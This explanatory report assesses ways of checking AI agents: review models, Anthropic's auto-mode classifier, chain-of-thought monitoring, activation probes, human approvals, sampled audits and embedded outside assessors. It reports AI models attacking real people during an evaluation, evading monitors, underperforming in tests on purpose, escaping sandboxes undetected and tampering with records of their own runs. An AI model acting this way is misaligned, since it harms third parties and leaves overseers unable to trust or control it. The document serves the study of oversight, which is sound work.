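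An objection is also more useful if it names the fault. Two of the models needed about three rounds of a bare "verification failed" message to repair as many mistakes as they did after one message naming the failed tests. A review model is therefore better suited to suggesting repairs than to certifying finished work. On some tasks, even its suggestions may not help. Qiu and Gill's *Adversarial Review* (2026) reports that a coding model solved 77% of problems with one reviewer and 75% with two, both within noise of its score without review.

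Mistakes with refunds are harder to undo than mistakes in code. If a reviewer wrongly objects that the customer hasn't received the $480, an agent that follows its feedback may send the money again. The review should happen before the payment, and any repair should go back through the policy gate.

Using a different company's model as the reviewer removes one known bias, which is that models accept their own wrong work more often than other models'. In BOBA, the three GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. The reviewers didn't know whose work they were reading, so they were probably repeating their own misreadings of the request rather than deliberately favoring their own work.

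The harness also has to confirm that the review happened. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a call to another model counts as a trustworthy review only if the system can show that the reviewer received the complete material, gave a usable answer and was independent. The researchers deliberately introduced faults to study three ways their own software could record a false success, one of which they had found during a live experiment. A company could easily overlook such a fault, because the refund stays unchanged whether the review silently fails or finds nothing wrong.

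### A monitor in daily use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is the most detailed public account of an action monitor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user's permission before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, a model called a classifier makes most of these decisions. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several of Anthropic's paid plans.

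Fixed rules first allow actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project to run without review. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands and web requests, before they run. It reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's text so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and removes tool results because they may contain an attacker's instructions. Including the agent's text and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When it read only the tool calls, without the user's messages, it missed even fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

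The classifier works in two stages. A quick first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged and can release it. Anthropic tested both on three sets of cases:

| | Ordinary calls by Anthropic staff (10,000) | Real overeager actions (52) | Synthetic data leaks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | Blocks 8.5% | Misses 6.6% | Misses 1.8% |
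| Both stages | Blocks 0.4% | Misses 17% | Misses 5.7% |

The 17% is a miss rate, so the classifier caught about 83% of the overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user allowed. The 0.4% is its false alarm rate on ordinary calls. The second stage cannot catch what the first stage missed. It released about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) tested 22 models as monitors on 3,010 samples and found a consistent trade-off between misses and false alarms, so a monitor's miss rate means little without its false alarm rate.

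The two percentages also apply to groups of very different sizes. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 calls, of which 20 are dangerous. The classifier would catch about 17 of those and miss three. With a false alarm rate of 0.4%, it would also block about 40 harmless calls, so only three in ten of its blocks would be correct.

Blocked calls must therefore not disrupt the work too much. Claude Code returns the refusal and the reason to the agent, which then looks for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person. A refund agent could work the same way, though somebody would also have to tell the customer about the delay.

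In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. A refund monitor could make the same mistake if a supervisor wrote "sort out this customer's account" and the agent merged two customer records. An approval that names the exact action avoids this ambiguity. Anthropic has also limited the classifier's discretion by adding categories, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that it is supposed to refuse even if the user asks.

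### Why measured miss rates vary

Anthropic has published several miss rates for auto mode, which differ because the test cases and versions differ. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands planted in a study with 1,053 paid testers. The testers approved far more of them. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research wrote attacks to defeat auto mode's classifier, and Anthropic used some of them to strengthen it. The classifier's miss rate across the whole set fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the strengthened classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

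That is good evidence of improvement, but Anthropic warns against taking the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Real mistakes are not necessarily easier to catch. The earlier classifier missed real overeager actions at three times the rate it missed synthetic leaks, perhaps because an overeager action looks like ordinary problem-solving.

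The 17% miss rate came from real behaviour, so it is the most relevant figure for a company mainly concerned about an overeager agent. It is also imprecise, because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases. Even if those cases are typical, a standard calculation puts the true rate between roughly 9% and 30%. They may not be typical, since somebody had to notice each one before it could enter the test set, and actions that nobody noticed may also be harder for a monitor to catch.

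A monitor's count of bad behaviour may also be too low. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute repeatedly adjusted a monitor that detects cheating to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples that people had found. The institute describes the resulting counts as lower bounds. A company that reports "our monitor found 12 unauthorised refunds last month" should also describe its figure as a lower bound.

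A test can also be too easy to show how well a monitor works. In an independent evaluation of attacks hidden in material that agents read, none of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode or any other added safeguard, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so almost all the resistance came from the models themselves.

The way researchers construct the test cases may matter most. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, November 2026) reports that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the researchers made the cases. A company comparing two monitors should therefore run both on the same cases. It also should not treat a published miss rate as a fixed property of the product and multiply it by another check's miss rate.

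Even a sound miss rate may cover only part of the review process. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, which covers monitors that read transcripts after the agent has acted, notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those flags survive later filters and reach a person. If a monitor flags 90% of bad refunds and a later filter discards 30% of those flags, staff see only 63% of the bad refunds. The company can measure this by planting known bad refunds among the transcripts and counting how many reach someone who can act on them.

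## Reading the agent's reasoning and internal activations

In the earlier example, the customer whose bank had already reversed the duplicate charge might have mentioned the reversal halfway down a long message in the ticket. If the agent opened the ticket and refunded the $480 anyway, it may have overlooked the sentence, or it may have noticed the reversal and paid because a refund was the quickest way to close the ticket. The tool calls, ledger, approval and signed receipts would be the same in either case, but the company should respond differently. An agent that overlooks things needs a check of the dispute system, but that check would not change an agent that prioritizes closing tickets.

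To tell the two apart from a single refund, the company has to look at the model's chain of thought or its internal activations.

### How a monitor reads the reasoning

Monitoring a chain of thought takes four steps:

1. The harness saves the reasoning text that comes before each tool call, along with the call and its result.
2. A monitor receives the instruction, the saved text and a specific question, such as whether the agent knew about the reversal when it proposed the refund. The monitor is typically another frontier model, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).
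3. The monitor returns a suspicion score and the passage it relied on.
4. If the score passes a threshold, the harness holds the payment and a person reads the passage.

A sentence in the agent's reasoning like "the bank has reversed this, but a refund will close the ticket" would settle the question, which no ledger could do. The company needs the full reasoning text to find such a sentence, but some providers return only a summary.

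Anthropic's auto mode instead hides the agent's text from its classifier. The classifier checks whether the user permitted an action, which depends on what the user wrote, so the agent's opinion adds little. Reading the agent's reasoning helps with a different question, whether the agent meant well. A company can therefore use both checks, as long as the reasoning text can only add suspicion and never clear an action that another check has flagged.

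*Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. A company could therefore choose a smaller model that reasons at length over a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance, and a monitor can detect more from its text, but the longer reasoning takes more computing. A weak monitor also does better when given more time to reason.

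To test its monitor, a company can run what OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* calls an intervention evaluation. The tester makes one controlled change to the agent's surroundings and checks whether the monitor can work out from the agent's reasoning why the behaviour changed. For the refund agent, the change might be a line in its instructions promising a better rating for closing cases quickly. If the agent now pays refunds it used to question, and the monitor can't find the reason in the agent's reasoning, the reasoning is a poor guide to this agent's purpose.

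### Why hard tasks leave a written record

Most language models are transformers, which pass each word through a fixed number of layers. If a calculation needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back as it produces later words. To carry out a harmful plan hard enough to need this, the model has to write at least some of it down.

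This was the main hope of Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several other organisations. They called the readable reasoning of that period an opportunity for safety, though they acknowledged that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. They warned that this opportunity might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

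The argument holds much better for some tasks than for others. An agent trying to drain an account through dozens of small refunds, each under the approval threshold and together under the daily limit, would have to keep track of totals and dates. Deciding to pay one $480 refund despite a reversal takes a person a few seconds, and no current model needs to write out its reasoning to do it. If the reason appears in the text, it is because the model habitually thinks in writing, which can change with the next version.

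### Text that leaves things out, and text that misleads

The model doesn't have to write everything down, so the text can be incomplete. It can also be wrong about why the model acted. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted an attack on the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

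A monitor reading that reasoning would probably conclude that the model had made an honest mistake. The direct questions suggest something less innocent, although they don't establish that the model was lying. Training may have made "this is only a test" a convenient thing to write before doing something forbidden. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the bad behaviour as important evidence, whatever the model's reasoning about simulation. By that standard, writing "the customer has not been reimbursed" doesn't excuse the refund agent's payment if the ticket plainly showed otherwise.

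A monitor can use an agent's actions to see through a poor excuse in its reasoning only when something is wrong with the actions themselves. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The reasoning is usually the main clue that an agent's purpose is bad.

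### What AISI measured in December 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, even when told that someone was monitoring them, and that such control was unlikely to be a major risk for the time being. That conclusion no longer held by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that Astra controls its reasoning text better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. According to the trade publication The Stack, an independent review by AISI also found the model more opaque than earlier ones.

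AISI has since published results for several models. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that monitorability depends on while testing models before release. They conclude that many are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) gives the main figures:

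| Property | Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems without written reasoning | Maths problems, graded by how long a strong competition student would need | At most about 6 minutes | GPT-6 Astra: about 40 minutes |
| Control over the reasoning text | Instructions to leave specified content out | Weaker | Stronger, but hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words |
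| Avoiding a monitor that sees only actions | Attempts to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach | Under 15% escaped without an alarm | Claude Mythos 5.2: 45%; a model code-named DERWENT: 32% |
| Awareness of being tested | Share of runs in which the model considered whether it was in an evaluation | No comparable figure | Claude Mythos 5.2: 96% in one test before release |

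The first result is the best supported and the most serious for text monitoring, because it means that fewer tasks require a model to write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks, not only mathematics, and its estimate is consistent with an AISI figure of 30 minutes. A forecast based on data up to April 2026 was that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. The minutes measure difficulty by human effort, and they may not carry over directly from maths problems to planning a fraud.

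Models' control over their reasoning text is less alarming so far. AISI measured it only when models were explicitly told to leave something out, and has no figures on how often they do so unprompted. Models also still find it difficult to control very long reasoning, so the tasks with the longest chains of thought are the best protected. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

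The 45% figure comes from the weakest of the simulated sandboxes, using a version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. It covers only runs in which the model tried to escape. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes happened in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex operations. Even so, the comparison with earlier models is a bad sign for anyone who plans to rely on monitoring actions when the reasoning becomes unreadable, because both sources of evidence are weakening at once.

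The other figures are harder to trust if agents can tell when they are being tested. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored. A monitor's miss rate on obvious test cases may therefore reflect how the agent behaves when it suspects a test.

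The causes look hard to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models can do more without written reasoning if they predict text better before any further training, or if their architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, and so can training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. *Monitoring Monitorability* had found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the models of its time. Both findings could be right, because a model can gain the ability to control its reasoning long before it uses that ability.

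### Training a probe on activations

A probe doesn't need the model to write anything. For each word the model processes, every layer produces a list of activations, often several thousand long. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. Suppose a toy model has two activations, and training has produced w = (2, −1) and b = −1.

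| Refund | Activations | w·x + b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 and 0.5 | 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 0.82 |
| B | 0.5 and 1.0 | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0.27 |

To find the probe's weights, engineers collect examples with known answers, such as 500 runs where the agent misled a customer and 500 where it was honest. They run each example through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and adjust the weights until the dishonest examples score high and the honest ones low. They then set the alarm threshold to give a tolerable false alarm rate on examples kept out of training. In use, the probe adds a few thousand multiplications per word to the billions the model already performs. A company needs access to the model's activations to do this, so it must either run the model itself or use a provider that offers the service.

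Each word in a run gets a score, and the engineers have to combine these scores into one. Suppose ten words out of 2,000 score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05. The average is about 0.054, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 0.9. The maximum keeps a brief signal from being diluted, but a long run has more chances to produce one high score by accident.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár et al., 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google has added to live deployments of its Gemini models. Those probes look for misuse by people, such as requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes that worked on short inputs did worse on long ones, and fixing this took both a different way of combining the scores and more varied training examples. The researchers also found it efficient to pair a probe with a language model. The probe, which uses less compute, screens everything,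 and the language model reads only the doubtful cases.

This deployment shows that probes are practical at scale, but it is weak evidence that they can detect an agent's hidden purpose, because people cannot label intent as reliably as they can label a request for malware.

### What a score of 0.82 means

At best, a score of 0.82 means that among examples like the training set, 82% of those with this score were dishonest. The chance that the agent is being dishonest about a live refund also depends on how common dishonesty is. Half of the training examples in the toy case were dishonest, so the evidence behind this score raises the odds of dishonesty by a factor of about 4.5. If only one live refund in 1,000 is dishonest, the same evidence gives a chance of about 0.45%. The score is useful for ranking refunds for review, but not for deciding whether any one of them is dishonest.

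Labeling the examples used to train a probe is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Real examples of deliberate wrongdoing are scarce, so engineers often create examples by telling a model to deceive. The probe may then detect the instruction, or role-play in general, and miss an agent that deceives without being told to. If most of the dishonest examples involve large refunds, the probe may partly be detecting large refunds. Testing it on dishonest examples made in a completely different way will expose some of these shortcuts.

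Some cases have no clear label. Mythos 5 reasoned that its targets were simulated and attacked them, which could be deception, carelessness or something that neither word fits. If an engineer labels such runs "honest error", a probe trained on those labels will treat them as harmless. A probe can be much faster than the people who labelled its examples, but it has no better source of truth about intent than their labels.

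A probe is also specific to one model, because its weights refer to particular positions in the activations and a new model arranges its activations differently. Even further training of the same model may change how it represents a concept, and Taylor lists measuring this drift among the research most worth doing. A company that updates its agent has to test the probe again and probably retrain it. The probe's scores alone can't show whether it misses the same cases as a monitor that reads the text.

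### How training can spoil a check

Once a developer has a monitor that detects dishonest reasoning, it is tempting to train the model until the monitor stops objecting. Suppose the monitor reads 1,000 test refunds, 50 of them dishonest, and flags 45 of the 50. The developer penalises the model for every flag. After training, the monitor flags only nine refunds. There are at least two explanations:

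| | Dishonest refunds | Share the monitor catches | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| The model became more honest | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| The model became harder to read | 45 | 20% | 9 |

The number of flags can't distinguish the last two rows. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the dishonest refunds or by no longer writing about them. Training may well favour the second, because a model that hides its reasoning keeps any reward it was getting for closed tickets. The hidden cheating in *Fixed or just hidden?* is an example. The same problem would arise if a developer trained a model to lower a probe's score, since the model could change how it represents dishonesty without becoming more honest.

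If the developer has never rewarded or penalised the chain of thought, a fall in suspicious reasoning is much better evidence that the model has improved. To preserve this evidence, the developer has to keep the chain of thought itself out of training. Holding back a second monitor that reads the same text isn't enough, because a model that has learned to write less will evade both monitors.

Developers broadly accept this advice, with qualifications. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that, all else equal, developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". OpenAI aims to avoid applying strong optimisation pressure directly to the chain of thought. Both statements leave room for exceptions, and neither covers indirect pressure. The same network writes the reasoning and the final answer, so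 rewarding polished answers may also change the reasoning. OpenAI's November findings suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning can give models more control over their reasoning text even when it isn't trained directly. Keeping the reasoning out of training is therefore worthwhile, but it will probably only slow the decline.

A company that rents its model can't control how the developer trained it, but it can make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If staff try ten versions of the agent's instructions and keep the one that produces the fewest flags, they may have picked the one that makes the agent explain itself least. They should choose a version by its results and look at the reasoning only afterwards.

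### Strong evidence when it finds something

The case for relying on these methods is that they provide more evidence of an agent's purpose than any other check. In May, Taylor thought people could usually catch models that deliberately did bad things, for example by reading their reasoning or because the models admitted it. Agents' reasoning has also stayed transparent in some serious incidents. 凤凰网 reports that this was the case when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own runs and weaken internal monitoring, and METR found no evidence that agents had successfully altered their reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

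Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, argues in *Astra is hard to monitor* that chain-of-thought monitoring is too fragile to depend on. He thinks it very likely that within a year it will no longer do what developers now use it for, and he sees no promising backup. OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, so losing it would matter a great deal. Taylor is more hopeful about methods that examine a model's internals, but also concludes that they are not mature enough to make up for what is being lost elsewhere.

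Both sides seem right, because they have different uses of the evidence in mind. Suppose one refund in 100 is dishonest, and the monitor wrongly finds incriminating reasoning in one of every 1,000 honest refunds. The next table compares a model that often writes down its dishonest reasons with one that rarely does.

| Dishonest refunds with incriminating text | Chance of dishonesty if the monitor finds such text | Chance of dishonesty if it finds nothing |
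|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 67% | 0.8% |

Incriminating text remains good grounds for holding a payment even when the model has become much less open. Clean text was only moderately reassuring for the first model, and for the second it barely lowers the chance from its starting point of 1%. The decline in openness therefore mainly weakens safety claims of the form "we monitor the agent's reasoning and have found no sign of a hidden goal", which rely on the last column, whereas an investigator relies on the middle one.

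A company can still make such a claim about a particular model if it has recently planted dishonest cases and measured how many its monitor finds. The claim should name the model version and the date of the test, and lapse when either becomes outdated. In their May report, Taylor and colleagues similarly ask developers to forecast whether the properties they rely on will last, so that their safety arguments "do not silently expire".

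## Using people: approvals, sampled audits and outside assessors

Monitors and probes need people to plant test cases, read flagged passages and act on them. People can also do the checking themselves. A supervisor who approves an action before it runs provides evidence that it was authorized, and an auditor who examines finished actions can find wrong results and side effects. Outside assessors can examine how a developer trained and monitored its model, which provides evidence about purpose.

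### Approving actions one at a time

Under the refund policy, any refund above $250 needs a supervisor's approval, so the protection depends on how carefully the supervisor reviews the request. The best recent measurements come from coding agents. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A company needs to know what share of bad requests people stop. The approval rate alone is little help, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

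Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers measured how often people stop a dangerous command when asked to approve it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, meaning that people who click "approve" often enough stop paying close attention.

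Anthropic's published counts allow a comparison with the auto mode classifier on the same commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' approval to the classifier would have stopped only six more commands. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only about 5% of those it allowed, where the company most needed a second check.

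Anthropic had an interest in this result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't risking projects of their own. A supervisor responsible for the company's money would probably do better, but even one who caught four times as many bad requests as the testers did would miss nearly half.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had used the mode that skips permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Results from real use also favour the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and a model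 graded the harm.

People object more often when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, though many rejections may reflect a preference for another design rather than a concern about safety. For refunds, this suggests asking the supervisor rarely and showing the evidence each time, including the customer's payments and any open dispute. A company that lowers its approval threshold from $250 to $50 to be cautious may weaken its protection against large bad refunds, because the supervisor will see far more requests and read each one less carefully.

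The company can test its own supervisors as the vendor did, by planting bad requests that cannot pay out. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice fits the experiment's results if such reviews are infrequent and the reviewer has time to investigate.

### How much a clean audit proves

An auditor has more time than a supervisor but can usually read only a sample. If a share p of all actions is bad, the chance that a random sample of n actions includes at least one bad action is:

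P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose 0.1% of refunds are bad and the company audits 300. The chance that the audit includes at least one bad refund is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. The other 74% of the time, the audit finds nothing and the company may conclude that its agent is faultless. To raise the chance to 95%, the company would have to audit about 3,000 refunds.

The same formula puts the chance of finding nothing close to e^(−np) when p is small, and this chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A company that finds no fault in n randomly chosen actions can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of bad actions is below roughly 3/n.

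| Refunds audited | Chance of including a bad one, if 0.1% are bad | Upper limit on the rate if the audit finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 300 | 26% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |

For a company that makes 5,000 refunds a day, a clean audit of 300 leaves room for up to 50 bad refunds every day.

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad refund in the sample. If the auditor recognises only half, the company needs to sample about 6,000 refunds for a 95% chance of finding one. An auditor who did no better than Anthropic's testers would need about 22,000. Spending longer on each refund can help more than reading more of them. Some faults can't be found with a sample of any size, because the auditor's records don't show them. For example, an auditor who sees only the company's ledger will never find a refund to a customer whose bank had already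 reversed the charge.

The auditor should also draw the sample from the payment provider's list, because a sample drawn from the agent's log can't include refunds missing from that log. The result applies only to the agent and period sampled, so the count has to start again if the model changes.

Audits have found serious failures that automated checks missed. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic audited 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's first agent breakout became public, and disclosed its own incidents. By then, the two companies had learned of breakouts only through manual audits and outside researchers, not through automated detection. If reviewers recognised every breakout, an audit of that size would have a 95% chance of finding at least one breakout of a kind that occurs about once in 47,000 runs.

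### Looking where faults are likely

Few companies can read thousands of refunds carefully, so auditors can use risk-based sampling to focus on actions that seem more likely to be bad, such as large refunds, refunds with a high monitor score or the first refunds after an update.

Suppose the agent makes 100,000 refunds in a month, and 100 of them are bad. The company's rules mark 2,000 refunds as risky, including 60 of the bad ones. The next table shows what the company would find by auditing 300 refunds, depending on where it draws the sample.

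| | All refunds | Risky refunds only | Other refunds only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds in the group | 100,000 | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Bad refunds in the group | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Bad refunds expected in the audit | 0.3 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 26% | Over 99.9% | 12% |

Risk-based sampling finds more faults than random sampling whenever the risky group has a higher share of bad actions than the whole, so it is better for a company that wants examples to learn from. However, the fault rate in the sample overstates the overall rate. If a risk-based sample of 300 refunds contains nine bad ones, its rate is 3%, which is thirty times the true rate of 0.1%.

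Weighting each group by its size can correct the distortion, but only if the company samples both groups. Suppose it audits 200 risky refunds and finds six bad ones, then audits 100 of the others and finds none. The weighted estimate is:

2,000 × 6/200 + 98,000 × 0/100 = 60 bad refunds

The true number is 100. The zero in the second term is also very uncertain, because a clean sample of 100 is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, or about 2,900 bad refunds among the other 98,000. With this split, the company has found six faults to fix but knows very little about its overall rate of bad refunds.

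A company that needs both should budget for them separately, with a risk-based audit to find faults and a larger random one to estimate the rate. The random audit also covers refunds that the monitor rates as safe. If a monitor's scores determine the whole sample, the auditor will seldom see the cases the monitor gets wrong. Random selection is harder for an agent to anticipate, which was one of Gans and Holden's conditions for deterring an agent that can conceal what it does.

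### What outsiders can find

A company's own auditors work for people who may lose money or their jobs if a bad finding becomes public. Outside assessors have different incentives and may notice things that insiders have stopped questioning. Apollo Research points out that an independent group can also examine sensitive material about a model and publish only its conclusion, so the material stays confidential.

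Two short exercises are good evidence that outsiders can find vulnerabilities that developers have missed. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found vulnerabilities. Both developers depended on those monitors and had a strong reason to find the vulnerabilities themselves.

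METR also led a broader assessment, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing.

METR examined whether the companies' internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that could withstand serious attempts to find and stop it.

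The conclusion is now nine months old, and METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. METR (2026) considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for risks of this kind than the usual assessment of one model at release.

### The case for working inside the developer

Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late or too narrow:

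- Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer is using the model internally, long before release.
- Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, and a test of the model alone cannot reveal those.
- A model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

An embedded assessor works inside the developer and can examine training records and internal use directly. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of internal agents, their security controls and permissions, and the models' alignment (whether they pursue what their developers intend). It also recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly.

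Developers have begun to accept outside assessors. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that METR had started to receive "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. METR's work at OpenAI includes an assessment of alignment, and METR has a preliminary agreement to assess monitoring, along the lines of a proposal it published in October. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the plans for both groups.

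| Assessment | Claim or question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| METR: alignment | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misaligned behaviour that its own tests and monitors missed? | Saved versions of the model, records of training and test runs, monitoring records |
| METR: monitoring | Do OpenAI's monitors withstand deliberate stress tests? | Terms still preliminary |
| Apollo: training | Training did not reward subversion | Selected models, training data, test results, flagged behaviour, conversations with researchers |
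| Apollo: testing | Strong tests do not draw out subversion | Safety tests and attempts to provoke it |
| Apollo: internal use | Models have not attempted subversion inside OpenAI | Evidence from internal use |
| Apollo: detection | Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion | Evidence from monitoring and reasoning text |

METR can set its own priorities within the agreed training run, so it can look for failures that nobody at OpenAI has thought of. The advantage of Apollo's approach is that it tests claims that can turn out to be false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" developers is premature, since companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. Apollo addresses this by specifying four claims itself. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026)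 argues that a developer must be able to make all four with confidence before it can safely continue.

One clear counterexample would refute any of Apollo's first three claims, but confirming them is much harder. Suppose OpenAI's agents completed ten million internal runs, and Apollo read 30,000 of them, chosen at random, and found no subversion. The rate would probably be below 1 in 10,000, but there could still be up to 1,000 subversive runs. Even that limit assumes that Apollo would recognise subversion, so the results on testing and internal use depend partly on the claim about detection. That claim looks hardest to defend, because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade monitoring.

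### Access, and the right to publish

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent assessors "employee-like access". The terms announced in November are narrower. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

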